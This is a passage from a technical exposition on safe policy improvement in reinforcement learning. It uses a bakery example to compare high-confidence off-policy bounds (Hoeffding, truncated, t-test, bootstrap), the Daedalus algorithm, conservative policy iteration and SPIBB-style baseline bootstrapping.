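Now suppose each customer visits ten times, the baker chooses a loaf at each visit, and the return is the share of visits that end in a sale. The expected returns are still 0.60 and 0.68, but the weight is now a product of ten ratios and can reach 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357.

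The customers with this weight are those who tasted sourdough on all ten visits. They would make up 35% of customers under π′ but are only one in 1,024 under the coin, so the estimate of how the new policy would do for this group depends on about a thousandth of the records.

Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to b. With 759 customers at δ = 0.05, the margin rises from 0.08 to 15.9, which puts the lower bound near −15 for a quantity that can't be negative. The baker would need about 30 million customers for the new policy to pass.

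Long episodes also change which policies are easy to test. With single visits, a timid policy that offers sourdough 60% of the time needs 5,393 customers at δ = 0.05, compared with 759 for the bolder policy, because the timid policy's gain is only 0.02. With ten visits, the timid policy needs about 144,000 customers, compared with 30 million for the bolder policy, because the timid policy's largest weight is only 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6. In long problems the test therefore favours policies that stay close to π_b, even when a bolder one would be much better.

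*Per-decision* importance sampling reduces the problem by giving each reward only the weight of the actions that came before it or produced it, since later actions can't have affected it. In the ten-visit case, this lowers the largest weighted return from 357 to about 80. In Thomas's experiments, a normalised version typically had 1.5 to 15 times less mean squared error than the ordinary kind.

Even so, the theoretical limit on a weight can be far larger than any weight that occurs in practice. Thomas recorded 500,000 episodes of up to 100 steps on a small grid, with a behaviour policy that moved at random in one of four directions. The average weighted return matched the new policy's true value, 0.900, to three decimal places. About 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. The limit b was about 9 × 10⁵⁹, and Hoeffding's margin is proportional to b rather than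 to the largest return observed.

### The three bounds of 2015

In their 2015 work on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared three bounds that do not depend on b.

Their *truncated concentration inequality* replaces every weighted return above a threshold c with c itself. Truncation can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on J(π′). With Y for the truncated values, Ȳ for their average and s² for their sample variance, the bound is

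Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √( 2s² ln(2/δ) / n ).

A large threshold c widens the margin, and a small one discards too much of the return. Thomas and colleagues choose c on a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound on the rest, because the proof holds only if the threshold does not depend on the values being truncated. Bottou and colleagues used a similar method in 2013 but took the threshold from the same data, which made their bound approximate. In Thomas's grid experiments, their bound was also looser than the exact bound.

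Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to leave a valley, shows the benefit of the truncated inequality. From 100,000 episodes with an average weighted return of 0.191, Thomas and colleagues used it to calculate a 95% lower bound of 0.154. The same formula without truncation gave −129,703, and Hoeffding's inequality gave −5,831,000. An older inequality by Anderson, which depends on the largest value observed, gave 0.055.

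*Student's t-test* replaces the margin with s/√n times a percentile of the t distribution. It assumes that the average weighted return is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large n. UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* applies the same test to regression.

The *BCa bootstrap* (short for bias-corrected and accelerated) estimates the distribution of the average weighted return from the data. The algorithm draws n weighted returns from the ledger with replacement, averages them, and repeats this 2,000 times. The lower bound is a low percentile of those 2,000 averages, adjusted for bias and skew. The method assumes that resampling the ledger approximates drawing a new one.

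For the bakery at δ = 0.05, if the sample average and variance equal their true values, the first two methods compare with Hoeffding's as follows:

| Bound | Customers needed, one visit each | Customers needed, ten visits each |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 759 | about 30 million |
| Truncated inequality | about 1,140 | about 150,000 |
| Student's t-test | about 290 | about 30,000 |

The truncated inequality does worse than Hoeffding's on single visits, because the weights are small and its larger constants outweigh the benefit of using the variance. On ten visits, it needs 1/200 as much data as Hoeffding's.

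Thomas and colleagues then checked how often each bound was wrong. They drew samples from a gamma distribution with a true mean of 100 and a long upper tail, calculated a 95% lower bound, and counted an error whenever the bound exceeded 100. The allowed error rate was therefore 5%. They did this 100,000 times for sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The truncated inequality produced no errors. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, while BCa's stayed around 5% throughout. When Thomas repeated the experiment with a million trials, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

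The t-test is conservative here because a sample that misses the upper tail has too low an average. The gamma distribution is an easy test, though, because its standard deviation is only 71% of its mean. In the ten-visit bakery, the standard deviation of the weighted return is about 12 times the mean.

### Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian tests

An algorithm that uses Hoeffding's inequality or the truncated inequality is Seldonian (called "safe" in 2015). One that uses the t-test or BCa is quasi-Seldonian ("semi-safe"), which means its failure probability is only approximately limited to δ.

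The t-test and the bootstrap only approximately limit the error rate to δ, and the actual rate can be much higher. Suppose a user demands an expected return of 0.995, and a new policy returns 1 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its expected return is 0.99. Suppose also that the policy is so close to π_b that all the weights are nearly 1. In 37% of datasets with 100 episodes, no failure appears. Every weighted return is then close to 1, the sample standard deviation is close to 0, and the t-test gives a lower bound of almost 1. The bootstrap does too, because it only resamples episodes in the dataset. Either test would therefore accept this policy more than a third of the time at δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 0.12 from the average weighted return and reject the policy.

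Thomas and colleagues defend the approximate tests by arguing that real environments change over time, so the exact guarantee is also only approximate. With many episodes, assuming normality may introduce less error than assuming a fixed environment. They add that medical researchers routinely rely on BCa. Both points are fair for large datasets with moderate importance weights, but neither helps when the outcome that matters is too rare to appear in the data.

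Another common shortcut, *weighted* importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It is much more stable, and Ozisik and Thomas say it works better in practice with less data. But it makes the values depend on one another, which breaks the assumption behind many of the exact bounds, and it is biased. With a single episode, for example, the weight cancels and leaves the raw return, which estimates J(π_b). In Thomas's grid experiments, BCa combined with a variant of this estimator exceeded the 5% error rate by a wide margin when the new policy was worse than π_b and there were few episodes. Thomas argues that this matters less than it seems for policy improvement, because the bounds were still reasonable lower bounds on J(π_b) and so rarely made a worse policy look better than π_b.

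The exact methods had error rates near zero in the same experiments, so they provided more safety than their users had asked for. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues judged that Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical, and called quasi-Seldonian algorithms a middle ground.

### Tighter bounds in 2025 and 2026

*Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact lower bound from betting, meant to narrow that gap. The test of whether J(π′) could be as low as 0.60 uses an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 euro and stakes a fraction β of her money on each customer. A weighted return of X multiplies her money by 1 − β + βX/0.60. If J(π′) were 0.60, this would be a fair game, and her chance of ever reaching 1/δ euros would be at most δ. If she reaches it, the baker can reject 0.60. The lower bound is the smallest value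 that the baker can't reject.

In the single-visit bakery, a gambler who stakes 7.5% each time multiplies her money by 1.15 after a sourdough sale, 0.95 after a rye sale and 0.925 after no sale. If customers arrive in their expected proportions, she reaches 20 euros after about 610 customers, compared with Hoeffding's 759. In the ten-visit case, the best fixed stake is about 0.08%, and she needs roughly 55,000 customers instead of 30 million.

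The baker doesn't know the best stake in advance, so Ryu and colleagues spread the first euro over all possible stakes. This requires more data (the single-visit figure rises to roughly 1,150), but the baker has nothing to tune. The bound needs no upper limit on the weighted returns. They also prove a guarantee for choosing among policies that scales with the standard deviation, whereas earlier guarantees scaled with the larger raw second moment. Their proof and tests of this guarantee are for one-step problems. The bound applies to any nonnegative random variable, but the standard deviation still grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

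*SNPL* (2025) extends the test to several objectives, with lower bounds that hold jointly even after the data have influenced which policies to consider, as long as the selection is stable enough. Its finite-sample version combines an empirical Bernstein inequality with a correction for multiple bounds, and may be conservative in practice. *PERRY* (2025) offers two ways to build confidence intervals from real and synthetic data together. According to *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), nearly all work on off-policy intervals assumes that the policy is known in advance. Seldonian algorithms usually meet that condition by searching for the policy on separate data.

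Importance weights can also be used to bound more than the average return. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) applies them to the whole distribution of returns. It uses the truncated inequality to bound the probability of a return below each of several levels, then joins these bounds into a band that contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The band gives simultaneous bounds on the mean, the variance and the average of the worst outcomes, so a baker who could not survive a 300-euro loss could test for that risk directly.

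All the tests above, as the baker has used them, assume that she fixes n in advance. If she looks at the result after 759 customers, finds it inconclusive, collects another hundred and looks again, she gives a bad policy a second chance to pass. In 2026 Bongers, at the Dutch research institute CWI, described a remedy called confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the user checks and whenever she stops. In a grid example, the probability of ever missing the true value stayed within the allowed error rate with a confidence sequence, but exceeded it with repeated use of an ordinary interval. Bongers's sequences rely on the central limit theorem, so an algorithm that used them would be quasi-Seldonian. The betting bound of Ryu and colleagues is also valid at every sample size, and it does not rely on that theorem.

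## High confidence policy improvement on Mountain Car and online advertising

In the last section, the baker tested a policy she had already chosen. An algorithm also has to find the policy, and it has only one set of records for both the search and the test. High confidence policy improvement, the 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, therefore tests a single policy on records that the search has not used.

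### Testing several policies on the same records

Suppose an algorithm tests two policies on the whole dataset at δ = 0.05, both slightly worse than the behaviour policy, and returns one that passes. Each test can wrongly pass its policy on up to 5% of datasets. These may be different datasets for the two policies, so the algorithm can return a worse policy on up to 10% of them, or 2δ. This is the multiple comparisons problem. The error rate grows with the number of policies tested, as the earlier case of 20 policies showed, so it is even higher for a search through thousands.

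In his dissertation, Thomas describes trying the obvious method, which uses the full dataset both to pick the policy with the highest lower bound and to check that bound against the standard. Its error rates in preliminary experiments were far too high.

One remedy is to test each of k policies at δ/k, so that the error probabilities add up to at most δ. In the single-visit bakery, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 253 × ln(k/δ) customers, which is 759 for one policy and 2,507 for a thousand. But this remedy fails if the baker can offer sourdough with any probability between 0 and 1, because there are then infinitely many policies.

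Thomas and colleagues test only one policy:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search for one candidate policy, using only the training set.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the candidate's expected return from the test set. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and No Solution Found otherwise.

A fixed training set determines the candidate, and the test episodes are independent of that training set, so the lower bound exceeds the candidate's true expected return with probability at most δ. Since this is true for every training set, it is also true on average over training sets. The error rate stays at or below δ however the search works, although a bad search wastes data by producing candidates that fail the test.

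The split sets aside some data for the search, so the baker needs 949 customers in all to have 759 for the test. Testing three policies at δ/3 on the full ledger would take 1,037. The split therefore needs fewer customers for any search that considers more than two policies, provided that the 190 set aside are enough to find a good one. Setting aside one-fifth is a rule of thumb, and Thomas leaves open whether another split, or several candidates tested at δ/k, would work better.

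Later papers took up the second idea. *CSPI-MT* (2024), which deals with policies defined by a cutoff, reports that a single candidate often fails the safety test when returns are noisy and the gain is small, so it tests several candidates. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) also keeps the split but corrects the bounds for the number of tests.

Other methods reuse the data. When *SNPL* shortlists policies, it adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the threshold, which limits how much the shortlist can depend on the particular records. It then widens the bounds to allow for the remaining dependence. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) compares policies that generate N answers and keep the best, where N = 1 is the behaviour policy. It calculates lower bounds on the gain that hold for all values of N together, and falls back to N =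 1 if none is positive. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas the 2015 split gives an exact guarantee at any sample size when the bound is exact.

### Searching for a candidate that can pass

A search for the highest estimated return tends to end at a bold policy whose estimate is too uncertain to pass the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore give each policy π the score

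f(π) = the predicted return of π, if its predicted lower bound is at least ρ₋,

f(π) = the predicted lower bound, otherwise.

The predicted lower bound is a forecast of the safety test's result. The algorithm takes the average and spread of the weighted returns from the training set, but calculates the margin for the number of episodes in the test set. With the t-test and m test episodes, for instance, the forecast is X̄ − t·s/√m, where X̄ is the training set average and s is the spread. The algorithm predicts the return with weighted importance sampling, whose bias can lead to a poor candidate, but the safety test does not use this estimate.

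In the ten-visit bakery, suppose the baker has 250,000 customers, 200,000 of them reserved for testing, and the training estimates are accurate. The bold policy, which offers sourdough 90% of the time, has a predicted return of 0.68. Its weights can reach 357, so Hoeffding's margin is 0.98 and its predicted lower bound is −0.30. The timid policy, which offers sourdough 60% of the time, has a lower predicted return of 0.62, but its margin is 0.017, so its predicted lower bound is 0.603 and it should pass the test. The search scores the bold policy by its lower bound, −0.30, and the timid policy by its predicted return, 0.62, so it selects the timid policy. An algorithm that maximised the estimated return would have chosen the bold policy and then rejected it at the test.

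If the search finds no policy that it expects to pass, it submits the one with the highest predicted lower bound.

### Limiting overfitting

With 50 episodes, the training set has only ten. A search over many policies can easily find one that would have done very well on those ten, mostly by repeating the actions taken in the lucky episodes. That policy is forecast to pass the test on the other 40 episodes, but it fails.

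Thomas and colleagues' *k-fold* variant limits this by keeping the candidate close to the initial policy π₀. It considers only mixtures of the form

μ(a|s) = α π(a|s) + (1 − α) π₀(a|s).

If π₀ takes an action 40% of the time and α = 0.5, the mixture takes it at least 20% and at most 70% of the time, whatever π is. Mixing also reduces the largest importance weights. Over ten visits with the baker's coin as the behaviour policy, a policy that always offers sourdough has a largest weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but an equal mixture of that policy and the coin has a largest weight of 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58.

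A small α prevents overfitting but also excludes the best policies, so the algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into up to 20 parts, searches for a policy on all parts but one, and scores the result on the part left out. It repeats this for each part and averages the scores. It then searches for a policy on the whole training set, using the α with the best average. The algorithm doesn't use the test set in any of these steps, so the proof still applies. Cross-validation is slow because each value of α can take 20 searches, so in the dissertation Thomas did not run this variant on more than 30,000 episodes of the advertising problem.

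### A single update on three problems

Thomas and colleagues tested their methods on three problems at δ = 0.05, with ρ₋ set to an estimate of the initial policy's expected return.

The first test problem is a 4 × 4 grid. The agent moves from the top left corner to the bottom right and loses one point per step, for at most ten steps. The initial policy is a decent handmade one with room for improvement.

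The second is Mountain Car. The agent observes the car's position and velocity, chooses to accelerate forwards, backwards or not at all, and loses a point for each step it takes to leave the valley. In the dissertation's version, each choice lasts 20 of the original time steps, and the best policy leaves the valley in five choices.

The third domain is online advertising, with data from the website of a Fortune 20 company. An episode is the history of one visitor. At each visit the policy chooses between two classes of advertisement and earns 1 for a click. According to the dissertation, the researchers trained a simulator on the company's data, and the algorithms learned from simulated visitors. The researchers could therefore measure each new policy's true performance by running it on thousands more simulated visitors, but no real visitor saw an advertisement chosen by these policies. If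 the policy picks a class at random, visitors click on only 0.27% of visits, so about 97% of ten-visit histories contain no reward.

On Mountain Car, Thomas and colleagues ran the non-k-fold version of the algorithm 100 times each with 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 episodes of data. With the truncated inequality, the strictest of the three bounds, it found improvements from 900 episodes. It may need fewer, since they tried no size between 200 and 900. The k-fold variant needed only 400. The bootstrap improved the policy with as few as 50, and the t-test's results fell between those of the other two bounds. With 5,000 episodes, all three methods went straight to an optimal policy.

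The strict bound needs much more data than the bootstrap because the first part of its margin is large when there are few episodes. Out of 50 episodes, 40 go to the test set, and two of those are used to choose the truncation threshold c. With the remaining 38 and the smallest c allowed, which is 1, the first part of the margin is already 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 900 episodes, 684 remain and this part falls to 0.013 for the same c, so the algorithm can use a larger c. A larger c helps because a few large values account for much of the average weighted return. In the Mountain Car data from the last section, where the average was 0.191, Thomas and colleagues found a maximum of about 316.

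The dissertation's results on the grid show when the k-fold variant helps. With 50 episodes, only the bootstrap combined with k-fold changed the policy, but with 700, every method improved it. The variant helped the strict bound a lot but slightly hurt the bootstrap at 700 episodes, because overfitting was no longer a problem and the mixture only limited how far the candidate could improve.

For advertising, Thomas reports improvements from as few as 1,000 episodes with the bootstrap. He also applied a strict test to one better policy chosen in advance. The existing policy had a click rate of 0.432%, and the new policy's true rate was 0.496%, almost 15% higher. From 100,000 visitors, Thomas calculated a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for the new policy, enough to confirm a gain of at least about 3%.

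### Daedalus, the repeated version

An algorithm that has improved a policy once can put the new policy to use, collect more data and try again. Thomas and colleagues call their repeated version *Daedalus*, after the father who told Icarus to be careful. It keeps a list of accepted policies, which starts with only π₀, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy on the list with the highest predicted return for β episodes.
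2. Add a fifth of the new episodes to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search for a candidate and test it, as before.
4. If it passes and its predicted return beats that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

Emptying the test set keeps the proof valid, because each candidate must be independent of the data used to test it. The first test set affects which policy runs next, and that policy generates the training episodes that determine the second candidate. Testing the second candidate on the first test set would therefore violate this independence.

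A variant called *Daedalus2* does this. It never empties the test set, so each test has more data than the one before, and it uses the test episodes to predict which accepted policy is best. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small, because the old test data affect later candidates mainly through the yes-or-no result of a test. They expect the strict bound to be conservative enough to outweigh this bias, which is plausible, but they do not prove a limit on the bias. With the strict bound, the original guarantee does cover Daedalus2 until the first change of policy, because π₀ generates all the data up to that point.

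"High Confidence Policy Improvement" recommends Daedalus2 and uses it in its experiments. On Mountain Car, a single update using 200 episodes and either the t-test or the bootstrap reached an average return of about 0.6, out of a maximum of 1. Daedalus2, which updates the policy repeatedly, reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of episodes, because better policies generate episodes that are more informative about even better ones.

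### Error rates in the experiments

Thomas and colleagues also counted how often the algorithm accepted a policy that was worse than the standard. This never happened on the grid or in advertising. On Mountain Car, it happened less than 0.6% of the time with every method, and the allowed rate was 5%.

The strict bound is conservative. It made no errors in the earlier experiment with gamma-distributed samples either, and on Mountain Car it needed 18 times as much data as the bootstrap. But the bootstrap's error rate was also below 0.6% here, compared with around 5% on the gamma samples, probably because the initial policies were easy to improve. The algorithm can make a mistake only when the candidate is worse than the standard. If 90% of candidates are better and the test wrongly passes 5% of the others, the error rate is 0.5%. An initial policy close to optimal would have been a harder test,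 because most candidates would have been worse.

The advertising experiment used only ten runs per method. For Mountain Car, one mistake in 100 runs would be 1%, so the 0.6% is presumably the rate per test. A run of 900 episodes in batches of 50 contains 18 tests, so the chance of at least one mistake in a run could be as high as 11%.

### The probability of a mistake over many tests

Daedalus applies δ to each test separately. To limit the probability of at least one mistake in k tests, let Eᵢ be the event that test i accepts a policy worse than ρ₋. Then

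Pr(E₁ or E₂ or … or Eₖ) ≤ Pr(E₁) + Pr(E₂) + … + Pr(Eₖ) ≤ kδ.

This is the union bound (Boole's inequality), which does not require the tests to be independent. Since no probability exceeds 1, the limit is min(1, kδ), where k counts every test, including those that end in No Solution Found.

The 2015 paper prints this limit as min(1, 2δ), which is wrong for k greater than 2. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects it to min(1, kδ), the form that already appeared in the dissertation. At δ = 0.05 the difference is large:

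| Number of tests, k | Printed limit, min(1, 2δ) | Correct limit, min(1, kδ) | If tests erred independently, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.098 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.994 |

The last column uses the same calculation as the baker's monthly reruns, and it shows that the printed limit can't be right when there are more than two tests. According to the erratum, min(1, kδ) may not be tight, and nobody had shown whether the slightly lower figure in the last column holds for Daedalus, whose tests share training data.

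A user who wants a 5% limit across a run of 20 tests can set δ = 0.0025 for each. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this doubles the data needed per test, because ln(1/0.0025) is twice ln(1/0.05).

*Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) instead limits the expected number of unsafe updates over a fixed period to a budget ε. This also limits the probability of at least one unsafe update to ε, because that probability can't exceed the expected number. The paper assumes that the policy in use doesn't affect the data used to train later candidates, so it avoids the feedback that complicates Daedalus2.

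### Which policy to compare with

In the pseudocode and the experiments, ρ₋ stays at the initial policy's performance. Suppose the baker starts at 180 euros a day and Daedalus raises this to 220. A later policy that earns 185 would still count as a success. The algorithm switches only to a policy it predicts will be better than all the earlier ones, but this prediction is not guaranteed to be correct.

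The user can instead raise ρ₋ after each change. *TAME* (2026), a paper on systems that repeatedly improve themselves, describes the repeated version as a test against the "incumbent". The baker's later policy would then have to earn 220. But a mistake would lower the standard for later policies. If a policy worth 150 passes by mistake and becomes the new standard, the next one has to beat only 150.

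*TAME* finds that when there are several objectives, losses accumulate if each policy has to match only the previous one. For example, if every update may reduce customer satisfaction by 1%, twenty updates can reduce it by 18%. Comparing each policy with the starting policy prevents this.

### Conservative policy iteration

Conservative policy iteration, the method from 2002 that can guarantee a change of policy, also mixes the old policy π with a new one, π′. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define each update as

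π_new(a|s) = (1 − α) π(a|s) + α π′(a|s).

Kakade and Langford use mixing for a different purpose. They define the policy advantage, 𝔸, as how much better the actions of π′ are than those of π, on average over the states that π visits. Even if 𝔸 is positive, π′ can be worse than π, because it may lead to states that π rarely visits and then choose badly there. With a small α, the mixture mostly stays in states that π visits often. If 𝔸 is positive and rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α = (1 − γ)𝔸 / (4R) guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸² / (8R).

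These steps are tiny. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and 𝔸 = 0.1, α is 0.0025, so the mixture follows the new policy in one decision out of 400. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The algorithm also has to estimate 𝔸 accurately before each update. It stops when the estimate falls below two thirds of a user-set tolerance ε, which happens after at most 72R²/ε² rounds. Knowing this limit in advance lets Kakade and Langford use the union bound to make δ cover the entire run, which Daedalus does not do. For four actions, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there are up to 7,200 rounds, and their version of Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.4 million episodes in each. (Their proof has a constant of 36 where the inequality gives 72. Using 36 would reduce the requirement to 0.7 million.) The guaranteed gain from one round can be as small as 0.00014.

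On the grid problem, a single change to the policy would have taken more data than the 1,400 episodes Thomas and colleagues used for their whole run. In the dissertation, Thomas calls the comparison unfair because Kakade and Langford wanted to show how the data requirement grows with the size of the problem, and did not intend anyone to run the algorithm with those numbers.

The two methods also guarantee different things. Conservative policy iteration guarantees an improvement in the average return from starting states drawn from a distribution μ, which the user chooses so that the method learns about states the current policy seldom reaches. It therefore has to be able to start episodes in those states. The baker would have to begin some days at one o'clock with forty loaves on the shelf, which is impossible with only a ledger of past days. Kakade and Langford acknowledge that an update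 can't always improve both the average return under μ and the return from the real starting states, so J(π), the baker's actual expected takings, may fall even when the guarantee holds.

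## Keeping the behaviour policy wherever data are scarce

The 2015 algorithm accepts or rejects a whole policy. Suppose the baker's ledger has records of many dry mornings but few rainy afternoons. A candidate policy that changes what she does at both times may fail the test because of the afternoons, and she then keeps her old habit on dry mornings too. *Model-based* methods can decide state by state. They estimate from the ledger how the bakery responds to each action and depart from π_b only where that estimate is based on enough records.

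The estimated probabilities are relative frequencies. If the baker made a full batch on 24 dry mornings and sold out on 18 of them, the estimated probability of selling out is 18/24 = 0.75. Once she has estimated the probability for every state, action and next state, along with the average rewards, she can calculate any policy's return in the estimated model, M̂. But the policy that does best in M̂ may do so because of errors in M̂. If she made a full batch on only one rainy afternoon, and it sold out because a coach party happened to arrive, then full batches sell out on every rainy afternoon in M̂.

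### Comparing both policies in the same model

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) replaces the single model with a set Ξ of plausible ones. A model belongs to Ξ if, for every state s and action a, its transition probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most e(s, a) in total. This limit shrinks as records of that state and action accumulate. It comes from a concentration inequality, which ensures that Ξ contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ.

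The standard method takes the new policy's return in the worst model in Ξ and requires it to exceed the old policy's return in the best one. Those are usually two different models, and at most one of them can be true. Petrik and colleagues therefore compare both policies in the same model M, and look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ J_M(π) − J_M(π_b) ].

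The example has two steps. In the first, the old policy earns 0 and the new one earns 1. Both policies then reach the same state, where they take the same action and receive the same unknown reward, either +10 or −10. The standard method compares the new policy's worst case, 1 − 10 = −9, with the old policy's best case, +10, and rejects the new policy, even though it earns exactly 1 more than the old one under either reward.

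The solution is sometimes a randomised policy. Suppose action A gains 1 over the old policy in one plausible model and 0 in another, while action B gains 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither action alone guarantees a gain, but choosing between them by a fair coin toss gains 0.5 on average in both models.

Since π_b itself scores 0, the best worst-case gain is never negative, so the solution is at least as good as π_b whenever Ξ contains the true environment, which is the full Seldonian guarantee. Petrik and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard, as is even finding the worst model for one given policy. Their practical algorithm assumes that the estimates have no error for the actions π_b takes. In a simulated website problem, it reliably improved on π_b and did much better than the alternatives when there were few samples. Optimising M̂ directly could give a policy far worse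 than π_b.

The assumption is reasonable for an old policy that always takes the same action in each state. But the baker's habit involves chance, and if it can lead to any action in any state, the algorithm treats all of M̂ as exact and offers no protection. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* makes this objection and proposes a simpler method, SPIBB.

### How SPIBB works

SPIBB needs a threshold, N∧, and takes three steps:

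1. Count how often each action occurs in each state of the dataset.
2. Wherever the count is below N∧, copy the probability that π_b gives that action.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest value in M̂. Recalculate the values under the new policy and repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose N∧ = 20 and the baker can wait, bake half a batch or bake a full batch. The values below are estimated takings for the rest of the day. Suppose also that their order stays the same when the algorithm recalculates them.

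| State | Action | Times recorded | Estimated value (euros) | Present habit | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten o'clock, dry | Wait | 60 | 90 | 50% | 0% |
| | Half batch | 36 | 105 | 30% | 0% |
| | Full batch | 24 | 118 | 20% | 100% |
| Ten o'clock, rain | Wait | 48 | 80 | 60% | 0% |
| | Half batch | 24 | 95 | 30% | 90% |
| | Full batch | 8 | 130 | 10% | 10% |
| One o'clock, rain | Wait | 14 | 40 | 70% | 70% |
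| | Half batch | 4 | 55 | 20% | 20% |
| | Full batch | 2 | 70 | 10% | 10% |

On dry mornings the baker has enough records of all three actions, so SPIBB picks the best one. On rainy mornings a full batch looks best, but that estimate is based on only eight days. SPIBB therefore keeps the probability of a full batch at 10% and moves the other 90% to half batches. At one o'clock in the rain, SPIBB leaves the baker's policy unchanged.

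A higher threshold makes SPIBB more cautious. With a threshold of 5, it would bake a full batch every rainy morning. With a threshold of 25, it would change the policy only on dry mornings, baking half a batch 80% of the time and a full one 20%. With an infinite threshold, SPIBB copies π_b everywhere and so becomes the do-nothing algorithm. With a threshold of zero, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning on M̂.

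### A guarantee with an error term

SPIBB's theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − G.

Here V_max is the largest possible return, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and G is the new policy's gain over π_b in the estimated model. The error term comes from concentration inequalities, so the probability is over datasets, as in the Seldonian definition, although Laroche and colleagues call the bound Bayesian.

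The threshold appears under the square root, so halving the error term takes four times as many visits. The failure probability δ is inside a logarithm and has little effect. The number of states matters much more because of the factor 2^|S|. This factor arises because an estimated distribution over next states can be wrong about any group of them, and the proof covers all 2^|S| possible groups. The logarithm turns the factor into about 0.69|S|, so the threshold needed for a given error grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

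An earlier result had a similar formula but required every state and action to reach the threshold, so one untried action made the bound useless. SPIBB removes that requirement, but in exchange its guarantee holds only up to an error. In the 2015 notation, the standard is now ρ₋ = J(π_b) − ζ.

This error can be enormous. The main test problem of Laroche and colleagues is a 5 × 5 grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N∧ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6, and the error term is

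(4 / 0.05) × √(0.1 × 25.6) ≈ 128.

The old policy's expected return is 0.4, so the theorem guarantees that the new policy's return is at least about −127, which even the worst possible policy achieves. Reducing the error term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits per state-action pair.

A user could recover the exact guarantee by replacing π_b only when ζ is zero or less, which happens when the estimated gain G is at least as large as the error term. In this grid the best policy's return is 0.6, so the largest true gain is 0.2, and confirming it would take a threshold of about 8 million.

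### What happened in the experiments

SPIBB did well with thresholds of 5 to 20, which are far too low for the theorem to be informative. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for the grid, where each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, and ran several algorithms on each. They measured the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning improved on the old policy on average, but its worst runs were catastrophic, at times even with large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them, and the algorithm relied on those examples. A method that maximised the worst-case return, without comparing it to the old policy's, learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of going to the goal. SPIBB's worst 1% of runs did at least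 as well as the old policy, except that they did slightly worse with a low threshold on datasets of ten episodes.

The 2015 importance-sampling method was also nearly safe, though more conservative on small datasets. Laroche and colleagues tuned its δ for performance and reported results for the best setting, 0.9, which permits a worse policy on up to 90% of datasets. The method's good safety record at that setting is further evidence of how conservative such tests can be.

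Another experiment used random environments with 50 states and four actions, and old policies of varying quality. When the old policy was only slightly better than acting at random, SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary reinforcement learning was safe and performed better. When the old policy was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. A user with a good existing policy therefore has the most reason to use SPIBB.

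A variant of SPIBB can also lower the probability of a rarely recorded action. If full batches on rainy mornings had looked worse than half batches, the original SPIBB would still bake them 10% of the time, but the variant would stop. The variant has no safety theorem, but it was usually safer than the original, probably because a competent old policy tends to avoid bad actions, so the rare ones are often bad. When the researchers collected the data with a random policy, an action's rarity was unrelated to its quality, and the original did slightly better.

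### The Soft-SPIBB error

SPIBB treats 19 visits and no visits alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget for each state:

Σₐ e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

A change in an action's probability counts more towards the limit ε when the action's estimated error e is larger. Suppose e is 0.2 for waiting and half batches, 0.5 for full batches, and ε = 0.14. The baker can move 35 percentage points of probability from waiting to half batches, since 0.35 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.14, but only 20 points from waiting to full batches.

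Nadjahi and colleagues described this method, Soft-SPIBB, as provably safe. Their proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly along an episode. After any action, the expected error of the next state and action must be at most κ times the current error, for some κ below 1/γ.

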